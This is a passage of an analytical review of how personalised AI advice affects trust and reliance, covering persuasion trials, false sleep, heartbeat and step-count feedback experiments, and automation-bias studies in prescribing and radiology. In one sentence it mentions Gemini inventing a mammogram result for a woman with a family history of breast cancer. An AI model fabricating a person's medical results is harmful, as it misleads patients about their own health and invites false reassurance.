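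The trial also measured how comfortable people were asking others for advice. After the five days, the control and memory groups were less comfortable asking friends and experts than before, but the survey group was not. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot drawing on a bank of survey data feels more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a person. If the same happened with health advice, the form of personalisation could affect whether people still take their questions to a doctor, but the trial tested something quite different.

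### Less uptake with nothing to remember

Oddly, both personalised groups were less inclined than the control group to take their chatbot's advice after the first session. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that reactance may be the reason, since a chatbot that seems to know someone before they have built any rapport may seem presumptuous.

That could explain the result in the survey group, but personal data can't have caused the drop in the memory group. In the first session, the memory chatbot had no earlier conversations to draw on, so it had no more information about its users than the control chatbot did.

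The instructions are a likelier cause, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote. Both personalised chatbots, but not the control, received a long set of rules on good personalisation, including that very few of their answers should be generic. Their printed prompts also include an instruction to match the user's tone and avoid catastrophising, which is missing from the control prompt. A chatbot told to personalise its answers but given no information about the user may well have sounded strange.

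Stated uptake then rose in all groups, and fastest in the survey group. Judging by the reported slopes, that group had closed roughly half of its gap with the control group by the fifth session. As in the comparison by Sayres and colleagues, some of the apparent effect of personal data could be due to the prompt.

### What the trial could have missed

A health assistant could affect reliance in ways this trial was not designed to detect. The chatbots had no medical records and were instructed to personalise subtly, without stating what they knew about the user. An assistant that tells Ruth to avoid ibuprofen "because you take apixaban" states what it knows about her. If people trust an answer because it cites their own data, a trial of subtle personalisation will underestimate the effect.

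In the paperclip task, every participant saw the same twenty suggestions, none of which drew on personal data. The task therefore tested whether trust from personalised conversations carries over to an unrelated problem, which is a much weaker test than testing whether people believe a wrong answer about themselves. Most adults can also work out that a paperclip won't slice bread, but many errors in health advice are much harder to check.

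Some of the "impossible" uses are possible. For example, a magnetised steel paperclip can replace a compass needle, but the scoring counted submitting that use as over-reliance. This affects all three groups equally, so it shouldn't favour any of them, but it makes the measure noisier and a real difference harder to find.

The trial was also too small to find modest effects. Akbulut and colleagues planned for 380 people per group, for at least a 90% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.30, but ended up with about 330. In the paperclip task, an effect of that size is roughly 0.7 of a suggestion out of ten. The 95% intervals for impossible suggestions reach about half a suggestion in the memory group and slightly more in the survey group. The trial is therefore good evidence against an effect as large as 0.7, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one, which could still matter for a product with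 hundreds of millions of users.

### Advice that people reported following

A larger trial did find a small rise in reliance. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 UK adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most asked for advice about their choice of health, careers or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. For about half of the advice-seekers, the model received their demographic details, their answers to questions about the problem, and their scores on questionnaires about depression, anxiety, sleep and physical symptoms. Some of the personalised context was therefore about health, although it came from the participants rather than from any record.

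Two to three weeks later, 77.7% of users of the personalised version reported following its advice, compared with 73.6% of users of the generic version. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.2 to 8 percentage points, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice the estimate.

This does not contradict the DeepMind result. On a standardised scale, a rise from 73.6% to 77.7% is an effect of about 0.1, a third of the size that Akbulut and colleagues planned for. A trial with about 330 people per group would detect an effect of 0.1 only about one time in four. Personalisation could easily have the same small effect in both settings, with only the larger study detecting it.

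The larger trial does not show whether people relied on the advice more than they should have. Luettgau and colleagues filtered out and replaced potentially harmful messages, which made up only 0.09% of the total, so participants had almost no dangerous advice to reject. They did not check whether the rest was right for each person. The personalised advice may simply have been better. People who followed it rated it slightly more helpful, and the personalised group had slightly higher well-being at the follow-up, though no higher than that of people who had only chatted about hobbies.

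If people followed wrong advice at the same rates as in the trial, 73.6% when it was generic and 77.7% when it was personalised, personalisation would need to remove only about 5% of the errors to offset the extra reliance (1 − 73.6/77.7). A medical record could plausibly do that, if it doesn't add as many errors as it removes. But the trial did not measure how often people followed wrong advice, and that rate could rise by more when an answer cites someone's own test results.

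People also followed AI advice about as often when the stakes were high as when they were low, and more than 60% followed it even in the high-stakes cases. This finding is not specific to personalised advice, but it suggests that users will not automatically become more careful when a conversation moves from sleep habits to drug doses.

These results rest on what people remembered and were willing to report. *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024) observed choices directly and found no rise in reliance. In its experiments, people could let an AI make decisions that affected someone else. Their average propensity to delegate was 0.39 when the AI was personalised and 0.40 when it was not, even though they thought the personalised AI's decisions would better match the other person's (1.94 on a scale from 0 to 4, against 1.54 for the non-personalised AI).

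### Why surveys find a stronger link

Surveys tend to find that people who see an AI as more personalised trust it more. Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?*, surveyed 1,343 people in seven countries who used language models for emotional support. Those who rated the models as more personalised trusted them more, as did those who rated them as more private or more humanlike. Amat-Lefort and colleagues cite earlier studies that link personalisation to trust in smart healthcare services and in AI-generated health advice.

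These surveys measure perceived personalisation, which is the user's opinion of how well an assistant adapts to them. People who like an assistant may rate it highly on everything, including trust and personalisation. Suppose half the respondents are enthusiasts who give it six out of seven for both, and the other half are sceptics who give it three for both. The two ratings will correlate perfectly, but giving the sceptics a more personalised assistant might not change their trust.

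Trust may also lead to personalisation. *Advice from a Doctor or AI?* (2024) reports three studies of people's willingness to share home-monitor readings, such as blood pressure. People were more willing to share them with an adviser they trusted more. They trusted doctors more than AI, but at the same level of trust they shared more readily with AI. Someone who already trusts an assistant may therefore give it more data and get more personal answers. A later survey would then show that trust and personalisation go together, even if the personal answers had not increased trust.

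Surveys of current users may also miss people who stopped using a personalised assistant because they found it intrusive or wrong. Statistical controls can help with some of these problems, but only for causes that the researchers measured.

The DeepMind trial assigned personalised chatbots at random. Perceived personalisation rose by 0.67 standard deviations in the memory group and 0.79 in the survey group, but perceived competence was no higher than in the control group. This is evidence against the idea that people trust an assistant more just because they find it personalised. The link could be stronger in emotional support or health, but the surveys can't show that either.

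In *Selective Trust*, van Arum, Genç and colleagues (2025) surveyed 184 people about a GPT-4-based tool for decisions about physical activity, and interviewed 24 of them. They concluded that trust depended on how nuanced the personal recommendations were and on how each person usually makes decisions. Someone who likes to weigh evidence may want to see the reasoning behind a recommendation, while someone who usually relies on others may want reassurance. If so, the same personalised answer could raise trust in one user and lower it in another, and a trial's average result would show neither effect.

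### Belief in invented predictions

People can feel that a statement is about them even when it isn't based on real information about them. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024), 238 people completed sham astrology and personality assessments and played a simulated investment game. They then read invented predictions about how they would behave as investors, supposedly from an AI, from astrology and from personality psychology.

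Participants generally found the fictitious predictions convincing. Positive AI predictions had a baseline validity rating of 5.10 out of 7. Astrology scored 0.66 points lower than AI, and personality psychology scored about the same. Participants rated the predictions as slightly more personalised than valid.

Lee and colleagues point to the Barnum effect, in which people accept vague, general statements as accurate descriptions of themselves. A chatbot could benefit from this without any records about the user. Many people will find it perceptive if it tells them that they push themselves too hard and don't always sleep as well as they should. The effect also helps explain why perceived personalisation is a poor guide to how much personal data a model has used.

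Participants found positive predictions much more believable than negative ones. Half of them, chosen at random, received positive predictions and the rest received negative ones. Those with negative predictions rated them 1.19 points less valid, a difference almost twice the gap between AI and astrology. If people treat health advice the same way, they will question a false alarm more readily than false reassurance, such as the mammogram result that Gemini invented for a woman with a family history of breast cancer.

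More analytical thinkers were not significantly more sceptical of the AI predictions. People with stronger paranormal beliefs found the predictions more valid, as did people with more positive attitudes to AI. Because every prediction claimed to be personal, the study doesn't show whether people would have believed one presented as general less. It shows that a claim can seem personal and convincing without being true, but not whether real personal data make a claim more convincing.

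### Personalised persuasion

Researchers have done larger experiments on whether personal information helps AI change people's minds about politics and other public issues. The best-known evidence that it does comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*. They had people debate online with either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, one side received basic demographic facts about its opponent, such as age. In the first version of the paper, with 820 participants, people who debated GPT-4 with this information had 81.7% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view than people who debated another human.

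The version published in 2025 has 900 participants and almost the same result. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) summarises it as a "success rate" of 64.4% and an increase in odds of 81.2%. Both figures express the same finding, since 64.4% corresponds to odds of 1.81 to 1. The 64.4% figure does not mean that GPT-4 changed the minds of that share of the people it debated.

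The 81% figure also compares GPT-4 with human debaters, so it combines the effect of using GPT-4 with the effect of giving it personal information. Without that information, GPT-4 still did better than humans, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.31). This alone does not show that personalisation made the difference, because two fairly similar effects can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. Isolating the effect of personalisation requires comparing GPT-4 with the information to GPT-4 without it.

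In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) compared personalisation with other ways of making a model persuasive, across 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. They tried both prompting and training models to tailor arguments to people's demographic details or initial opinions. According to Akbulut and colleagues, personalisation had only a small effect compared with the size of the model, its later training and the rhetorical strategy in its prompt.

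Other experiments have had mixed results on whether personalisation has any effect. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* describes four studies by Matz and colleagues, with 1,788 participants, in which personalised messages from ChatGPT influenced people more than generic ones. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review, describes an experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts in which GPT-4 tailored political messages using up to nine facts about each reader. On average, the tailored messages were no more effective than one well-written generic message.

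Most of these results are consistent with a small average effect. The study by Hackenburg and colleagues deserves the most weight for political arguments because it is by far the largest and compares personalisation directly with the alternatives. Knowing a reader's age and politics may not help much in choosing an argument about taxes, especially if the generic argument is already good.

In the political persuasion experiments, personal information mostly changed how a model argued for a position that someone had already chosen, but in health, a medical record can change which advice is right. If a patient is allergic to penicillin, for example, a model should recommend a different antibiotic, and the patient has a good reason to follow that recommendation over a generic one. Reliance could therefore rise more in health than in politics, and some of the rise would be justified, though political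 experiments can't show how much.

### Experiments with real data from the body

No published experiment appears to have given people health advice with and without their own medical records or wearable data and then measured whether they trusted or followed it. Sayres and colleagues varied the record, but no patients read the answers. Luettgau and colleagues varied personal information and asked people what they did, but the information came from questionnaires.

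The closest experiment with real sensor data is small and not about health. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wore a virtual-reality headset that recorded their heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against their opinions on subjects such as education and social media. The model received the sensor data in only two of the conversations. Participants learned about the sensing only halfway through the experiment.

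Before they knew, they rated the chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness when it had the data and 2.33 when it did not. Across all four of their conversations, they also moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 when it had the data (53%) and 12 of 46 when it did not (26%). These figures exclude three conversations in which the person began with a neutral view.

The effect is larger than any effect on trust or reliance in the DeepMind trial, but it may not come from the data alone. When Wei and colleagues gave the model the sensor data, they also told it to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. In an earlier test, judges compared replies written with and without the data and the instruction. They saw signs of adaptation to emotion in 99.6% of judgements when the model had both, 15.1% when it had only the instruction and 2.8% when it had only the data. The data therefore made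 little visible difference without the instruction. The main experiment never tested the instruction without the data, and 24 people are too few for a precise estimate.

Once participants knew about the sensing, the difference in persuasiveness shrank to 0.33 points and was no longer significant. The disclosure may have made them warier, but the conversations after it always came last, so tiredness or familiarity could also explain the change.

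Personal data could also affect trust by leading a chatbot to ask fewer questions. With sensing on, the conversations were slightly shorter, and an average of 68% of the chatbot's replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% without it. Wei and colleagues could not tell from the conversation logs whether this made the chatbot more persuasive. A health assistant that already has someone's medication list may also ask fewer questions, and might therefore sound more certain. In Ruth's case, it might not ask whether she still takes apixaban.

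## How people respond to false readings about themselves

Ruth knows which drugs she takes, so she can catch a mistake about apixaban if the assistant mentions it. People are usually less certain how deeply they slept, how stressed they are or how far they walked last Tuesday, so a wrong reading could override their own impression. Researchers have tested this by showing people altered or invented data presented as their own.

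These experiments test how people respond after seeing a reading. In almost all of them, every participant received supposedly personal data, so they show what wrong personal data can do, but not whether a wrong general statement would have less effect. They also measured different responses, and a person's beliefs, feelings and behaviour may not change together.

### A random meter and a misleading label

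In *Dice in the Black Box*, Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2017) asked 12 people to write about three recent events that had affected them emotionally. As they typed, a gauge called the E-meter supposedly showed how positive or negative their writing was. It actually moved at random after each word of more than four letters, drifting slowly up or down.

The median rating for the meter's accuracy was 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate". Some people tested the meter by typing happier words and watching what happened, and many of them still found it slightly accurate. One person explained a mismatch by writing, "I did not give it enough to work with". Three seemed to think it could detect how they really felt, beyond what they wrote. One of the three thought the writing deserved a nearly neutral reading, but noted that the week had been hard.

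Twelve people are too few to show how common such trust is, and the researchers changed the system after each of the first four participants. A meter that can drift only two ways will also match many people's moods by chance, so some participants may have seen little reason to doubt it. The experiment tested whether participants believed the meter, but not whether it changed their mood or later behaviour.

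In *On Being Told How We Feel*, Hollis and colleagues (2018) tested whether labelling real sensor data from 64 people changed how they felt. The sensor measured skin conductance, which can rise with stress or excitement. The researchers told some people the data meant they were "stressed", told others it meant they were "alert and engaged", and showed the rest the data without a label. According to Dritsa and Houben (2025), in *The Data-Expectation Gap*, the negative label increased stress and the positive one reduced it. Some people overrode their own judgment because they believed the system had privileged access to their emotions.

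The signal in this experiment was real, and only its interpretation varied. A health assistant also interprets signals, so it could mislead someone about their stress even if the sensor worked perfectly.

### Feeling tired because of a sleep score

In *Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports* (2018), Gavriloff, Sheaves and colleagues gave 63 people with insomnia a watch that supposedly measured their sleep. When the participants got up, the watch showed each of them a randomly assigned good or bad result. By the evening, people with bad results felt less alert (d = 0.79) and more sleepy and tired (d = 0.55) than those with good ones. An effect of 0.79 means that the average person with a bad result felt less alert than nearly four in five of those with a good one.

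The two groups performed almost equally well on a computer test of vigilance (d = 0.12), although with 63 people the true difference could be as large as about 0.6. In a "placebo sleep" experiment described in The Psychologist, however, students scored higher on arithmetic and word-association tasks if researchers told them they had slept well than if told they had slept badly. Their own sense of how they had slept did not predict their scores. But PsyPost's *Think positively about sleep by all means* finds "many holes" in how the researchers reached their conclusions, so the evidence for an effect on performance is weaker than the evidence for an effect on feelings.

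In a smaller experiment that also recorded what people did, *Misperception of sleep can adversely affect daytime functioning in insomnia*, Semler and Harvey (2005) studied 22 university staff and students with insomnia. On three mornings, a bedside display showed each person a sleep score of 1 (poor) or 4 (good). A wrist motion sensor recorded almost the same amount of sleep before poor scores (7.2 hours on average) as before good ones (7.3 hours).

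After a bad score, people had more negative thoughts, felt sleepier and paid more attention to signs of tiredness such as heavy eyes. They also had higher totals on a combined scale of what psychologists call safety behaviours, such as napping, cancelling social plans and exercising less. People reported more of these behaviours after sleeping more than 6.5 hours and receiving a bad score than after sleeping less and receiving a good one. This comparison is tentative because only eight nights combined less sleep with a good score.

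Neither insomnia experiment had a group that received no score. The differences could therefore mean that bad scores made people feel worse, that good scores made them feel better, or both.

Robson, Ellis and Elder (2022), in *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal*, tested whether false feedback affected people on the following nights. They asked 54 self-described good sleepers to keep a sleep diary. After a week, they emailed each person a score of 92 or 22 out of 100, supposedly calculated from the diary. Among the 46 people with complete data, the bad score did not significantly change how active their minds were before sleep, how long they reported sleeping, or how anxious they felt.

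Robson and colleagues' participants averaged 9.28 on a standard questionnaire about sleep problems, where a score above 5 usually indicates poor sleep. That is almost the same as the 9.6 in Semler and Harvey's insomnia group. The study's design may therefore explain its result better than the researchers' suggestion that good sleepers can dismiss a bad sleep score. A single email may have less effect than a score that appears on waking. A bad score may also affect the day more than the night, and the study did not measure daytime tiredness.

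### False heartbeats

False readings can also change how much something hurts. In *Exposure to false cardiac feedback alters pain perception and anticipatory cardiac frequency* (2026), Parrotta, Bach and colleagues played 34 people a heartbeat, supposedly their own, for a minute before giving them an electric shock. When the beat was faster than their real one, they rated identical shocks as more intense (d = 0.57) and more unpleasant (d = 0.48) than when it was slower.

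Participants' actual heart rates were slightly slower during the fast feedback than during the slow feedback, so the false reading changed their heart rates but did not make them match it. Parrotta and colleagues had predicted this because the heart typically slows when people expect pain.

A second group heard an unrelated tone at the same range of speeds, and the effects were much weaker. This comparison is the closest these experiments came to varying personalisation, since only the heartbeat seemed to carry information about the listener's body. But the two sounds also differed in other ways, and a heartbeat may be more alarming than a tone even when it is someone else's.

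Older research on false heartbeats has had mixed results. *Physiological feedback technology for real-time emotion regulation*, a systematic review, covers 22 studies of heartbeat feedback. In the earliest, by Valins, men looked at pictures of women while hearing recordings that were supposedly of their own heartbeats. They rated the pictures higher when the heartbeat changed, whether it sped up or slowed down. One later experiment found the same pattern, but in another the slowing heartbeat produced the lowest ratings.

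Some effects may not require a false belief. Zhao, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Translation Effectiveness of Offset Heart Rate Biofeedback as a Mindless Intervention*, studied 26 people with risky drinking habits. Half of them felt a vibration on the wrist that was 30% slower than their heartbeat. This group reported less craving for alcohol than the comparison group, but no less anxiety. The researchers had said that the vibration might not match their heart rate, so they had little reason to think their hearts had slowed. A slow rhythm may calm the body directly, or the vibration may have been a distraction, since the comparison group felt none.

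### A step count that was 40% too low

*Effects of Wearable Fitness Trackers and Activity Adequacy Mindsets* (Zahrt, Evans and colleagues, 2023) describes the longest of these experiments, which lasted five weeks. Participants had little experience of tracking their steps, and each was given an Apple Watch. After a week with no step count, one group saw their true count, another saw a count 40% too low, and a third saw a count 40% too high. A fourth group saw their true count and also learned to take a more positive view of their activity. The analysis covers 162 people, about 40 in each group.

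The table shows the average change in the first three groups after the counts appeared. Higher scores for belief and mental health are better.

| Measure | True count | Count 40% too low | Count 40% too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that their activity was adequate (1–7) | +0.29 | −0.16 | +0.14 |
| Mental health (1–5) | +0.15 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Resting heart rate (beats a minute) | +0.8 | +3.9 | +3.6 |
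| Average blood pressure (mmHg) | −2.4 | +1.7 | +1.0 |
| Reported intake of fatty food | −0.37 | +0.20 | −0.25 |
| Real steps per day | +211 | 0 | −275 |

In the group shown counts that were too low, someone who walked 7,000 steps a day would see only 4,200. Relative to the true-count group, these people came to think less of their activity, and their self-reported mental health and diets worsened. But they didn't walk significantly more or less. Some may have tried to catch up while others gave up, or the count may not have affected how much they walked.

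Inflated step counts had little effect on belief. Zahrt and colleagues suggest that 7,000 and 9,800 steps seem similar because both fall short of the popular target of 10,000, while 4,200 seems low.

The physical results are less convincing than they first appear. Resting heart rate rose almost as much in people whose counts were too high as in those whose counts were too low, so discouragement is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Average blood pressure fell in the group that saw only the true count, and this fall accounts for more than half of the reported effect. It rose in every other group, including the fourth, which also saw true counts.

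The groups also started with different belief scores, 3.73 in the low-count group and 3.18 in the true-count group. After four weeks of false counts, people in the low-count group still rated their activity slightly higher than those in the true-count group, at 3.57 against 3.47. Some of the apparent effect could therefore be scores drifting back towards the average.

Zahrt and colleagues describe the study as exploratory and did not correct for the number of tests. The low-count and true-count groups differed significantly on seven of the 18 measures in the main results, when about one would be expected by chance. It is unlikely that all seven differences were due to chance, but some may have been, and because the measures are related, the results are not independent. The evidence that a false count can change what people believe is stronger than the evidence that it harms their health.

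### How a false reading can seem to confirm itself

If a false reading changes how someone feels or behaves, the change may appear in later data. An assistant could then treat that data as independent evidence that the first reading was right.

Daniel, an invented user, has a watch that reports sleep efficiency, the share of time in bed that he spends asleep. On Monday night he sleeps normally, but the watch reports too low a figure, and the assistant tells him he slept poorly. He feels tired on Tuesday, tells the assistant so, and goes to bed an hour early. He sleeps for his usual seven hours but spends nine hours in bed instead of eight, so his sleep efficiency really does fall.

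In the second round, the assistant has two low readings and a complaint of tiredness. It tells Daniel that he seems to have a sleep problem. He takes a long nap on Wednesday afternoon and sleeps less that night.

| Night | Hours in bed | Hours asleep | True efficiency | Efficiency shown by the watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 8 | 7 | 88% | 80% |
| Tuesday | 9 | 7 | 78% | 78% |
| Wednesday | 9 | 6.5 | 72% | 72% |

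The data now show three nights of worsening sleep and a matching symptom. Only Monday's figure is wrong, but it led to the others. Checking the watch on Thursday would not reveal the mistake, because the watch is accurate by then.

A false sleep score could make people feel tired and change their behaviour in ways that worsen their sleep, which a device would then record. Studies support parts of this sequence. Gavriloff and colleagues found that false results affected tiredness. Semler and Harvey found that false scores affected safety behaviours as a whole, though they gave no separate result for napping. Neither experiment showed that a false score led to worse sleep, and Robson and colleagues found no change in reported sleep.

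Even if the loop exists, its effect may fade. Suppose that each drop Daniel sees causes a real drop half as large the next night. A single 8-point error would cause a real drop of 4 points, then 2, then 1. But if the watch repeated the error every night, the real drop would level off at 8 points, and the watch would show a drop of 16 because it would add its own 8-point error on top of the real drop. The table assumes a stronger response, in which each real drop is larger than the one he saw the day before. Nobody has measured how strong such responses are.

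A false reading can also improve later data. Dritsa and Houben describe someone whose watch counted vibrations from construction work as steps while they weren't wearing it, which earned them a 30,000-step badge. The person knew the count was wrong, but it motivated them to walk for real to earn the 35,000-step badge. In the experiment on pain, a real heart-rate monitor would have contradicted the false heartbeat.

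### When people reject a reading

People can easily reject a reading that conflicts with a plain fact, such as a watch's count of flights climbed in a home without stairs. Some also reject readings that conflict with how they feel. Dritsa and Houben describe exercise research in which people who were strongly aware of their bodies trusted their feelings over the device's data, and used the device mainly to confirm what they already thought.

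The sleep experiments avoided strong conflicts between the false scores and participants' own sense of how they had slept. Semler and Harvey dropped the top score of 5 because people in a pilot test did not believe it. They also did not ask participants how they thought they had slept, to keep the false scores believable. Robson's participants wrote down how they had slept each morning, which may have made them harder to mislead, though that study differed in many other ways.

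The pilot test also shows that people don't always find good news more believable. People with insomnia doubted an excellent sleep score, whereas people in the study of invented predictions about investors found positive predictions more believable than negative ones. People may judge a reading partly by how well it fits what they already think of themselves.

People can also detect a false reading by comparing it with a second source. Zahrt and colleagues excluded nine participants for using other activity apps or comparing their counts with friends'. Seven of the nine, and four other participants, had correctly guessed that their counts were false.

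Excluding people who don't believe a false reading makes such readings look more powerful than they would be in ordinary life. Semler and Harvey left out six of 28 otherwise eligible people because they did not believe the scores. If the scores had no effect on those six, the average effect on all 28 would be about a fifth smaller than the effect on the 22 who remained.

People do not always correct a result they doubt. Springer and colleagues describe an earlier study of KnowMe, a program that inferred users' personalities from their social media posts. Users could change their profile, but some hesitated even when they disagreed with it. If people treat health data the same way, some will notice errors in an imported record and leave them uncorrected.

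### From a number to a conversation

Most of these experiments used a number, a label or a sound, and none used a conversational adviser. A chatbot can explain why a sleep score is low, connect it with last month's blood test and answer objections, which could make a false reading more convincing. It could also ask how the user feels before showing the score, which might make the reading easier to reject. The DeepMind trial had conversational advisers but didn't give people false readings about themselves.

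Real readings can be useful when they are explained. *Does providing feedback and guidance on sleep perceptions using sleep wearables*, a trial with 113 people who had insomnia symptoms, gave half of them data from a Fitbit and a headband that records brain activity, and help interpreting it. The others learned about sleep and good sleep habits. After five weeks, those with the data and guidance had milder insomnia than the others. The trial tested the data and guidance together, so the benefit of each on its own is unknown.

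None of the experiments used a false diagnosis, medication list or laboratory result, which could do harm if someone acted on it. A false sleep score would be a safer way to study the effect of conversation. Researchers could give one group the score as a bare number and another group the same score as part of a chatbot's explanation. A third group could get the same explanation as a statement about people their age, to show whether the personal reading made the difference. Participants would need to record how they slept before seeing any score, so that researchers could tell whether the reading had changed their minds.

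## What people do when the advice is wrong

Wrong advice about a drug can do more harm than a false sleep score, because following it can put someone in hospital. How often people follow wrong advice is the second factor in calculating harmful acceptances. Most of the older evidence on this comes from clinicians.

In the experiments below, researchers deliberately gave people wrong suggestions and recorded how people responded. The evidence covers only this response, and none of the experiments compared advice based on a person's own data with generic advice.

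### False alarms and missing alarms

Researchers divide automation bias into commission errors, in which people act on a wrong suggestion, and omission errors, in which they miss something the machine did not flag. Suppose a prescribing system wrongly warns that an antibiotic will interact with a patient's blood-pressure pill. A doctor who then withholds the antibiotic makes a commission error. If no warning appears when a doctor orders penicillin for an allergic patient, and the doctor goes ahead for that reason, that is an omission error.

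*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) tested both forms with 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree. Each student prescribed drugs for nine fictional patients in a simulated system. Every patient's list included one drug that was clearly unsafe for them, and in one case potentially lethal. For three patients, the system flagged the unsafe drug. For another three, it missed the unsafe drug and flagged a safe one instead. For the remaining three, it made no checks, and the students knew this.

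| Support from the system | Cases in which students missed the real error | Cases in which students withheld a safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct alerts | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong alerts | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Students caught 51% of the errors without any support and 22% with the faulty system, so the system led them to miss more than half of the errors they would otherwise have caught. The 77.8% they missed with the system overstates its effect, because it includes errors they would have missed anyway. False alarms had an even larger effect, since students rarely withheld the safe drug without one.

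Lyell and colleagues warned the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and told them to always check the built-in drug reference, which they could open from the alert. Some students also ignored correct alerts, often because the patient already took the drug regularly. A patient's history can therefore give people a reason to reject good advice as well as bad.

A system that is sometimes wrong can still be worth having. Counting all prescribing errors, the students made 320 with no support, 132 with correct alerts and 597 with wrong ones. If they behaved the same way however often the system failed, it would reduce errors overall as long as it was wrong for fewer than about 40% of patients:

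(320 − 132) ÷ (597 − 132) = 0.40

People probably would not behave the same way with a more accurate system. Lyell and colleagues cite research showing that highly accurate automation increases automation bias, so a better system may fail less often but leave its users less prepared when it does.

### When right decisions become wrong ones

Researchers studied automation bias in aviation before they studied it in medicine. *Automation bias and prescribing decision support* (Goddard, 2012) reviewed 74 studies of how people use computer advice, including 26 on aviation and 30 on healthcare. Few of these studies set out to measure what happens when the advice is wrong.

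Goddard pooled four healthcare studies, three of them on electrocardiograms, that compared clinicians who received wrong computer advice with clinicians who received none. Clinicians who received the wrong advice made the mistake it suggested in 54% of decisions, compared with 42% for those who received no advice. After weighting the studies, Goddard estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%).

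A stricter measure counts only decisions that were right before the advice and wrong afterwards. In four other studies in the review, this happened in 6% to 11% of cases. Advice also corrected wrong decisions, often more frequently than it turned right ones wrong. In one of the four studies, clinicians' share of correct answers rose from 29% to 50%, although 7% of answers went from right to wrong.

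Goddard then ran an experiment in which 26 British general practitioners made 520 prescribing decisions, first without advice and then with it. The advice was right 70% of the time. The doctors' accuracy rose from 50.4% to 58.3%, and they changed from a right answer to a wrong one in 5.2% of cases.

That 5.2% is small partly because most of the cases offered no chance of such a mistake. The advice was wrong in only 30% of them, and the doctors' first answers were right about half the time. If the same was true when the advice was wrong, only about 15% of cases combined a right first answer with wrong advice. Assuming all the harmful changes happened in those cases, wrong advice overturned the right answer in about a third of them.

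*Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious-disease medicine, describes a study of ECGs that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

### Cancers that the software did not mark

Experienced specialists also follow wrong suggestions. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

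| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were right, so a test with only correct suggestions would not have shown the value of experience. As Diagnostic Imaging noted, the study had no comparison with radiologists working without AI. Some of the fall in performance could therefore be because the mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder to read.

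In a smaller experiment, reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers examined 60 cases without help, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. On cancers the tool had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it.

When the software had not marked the cancer, eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer and shorter fixations on the images than in the unaided round. The readers appear to have searched these images a little less thoroughly.

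False alarms did not have the same effect. On normal mammograms that the tool had wrongly marked, the readers correctly ruled out cancer more often with the tool (39%) than without it (21%). In one example, six of the ten readers saw a suspicious area without the tool, but only two did with it, even though it had marked three areas. The tool gave those areas low suspicion scores, from 10% to 35%, which may have reassured the readers.

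The medical students showed the opposite pattern, with false alarms misleading them more than missing ones. A radiologist can look again at a marked area and judge it, but has to search the whole image to find an unmarked cancer. Similarly, someone using a health assistant can question a drug interaction that it mentions, but would have to check the whole medication list to find one that it missed.

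### A bad reason that looked like an explanation

If people follow wrong advice because they cannot see where it comes from, an explanation should help. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 US hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

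*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes a study in which clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate without AI. A standard AI model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. The researchers also showed the clinicians predictions from deliberately biased models, including one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points.

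Half of the clinicians also saw a heat map showing which areas of the chest X-ray had influenced the prediction. For the biased models, the maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in older patients, which should have been a warning. These clinicians' accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. The heat maps appeared to improve accuracy by 2.3 points, but the 95% interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have made no difference.

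This experiment is relevant to personalised advice because the biased model's error came from a true fact about the patient, who was over 80. A health assistant that attributes a user's cough to a condition in their record may be making the same kind of mistake. Citing the record would show that the user has the condition, but not that it caused the cough.

A heat map is also hard to interpret, even for a doctor. An explanation in words might be easier to check, but it might be more persuasive.

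### When human and chatbot errors add up

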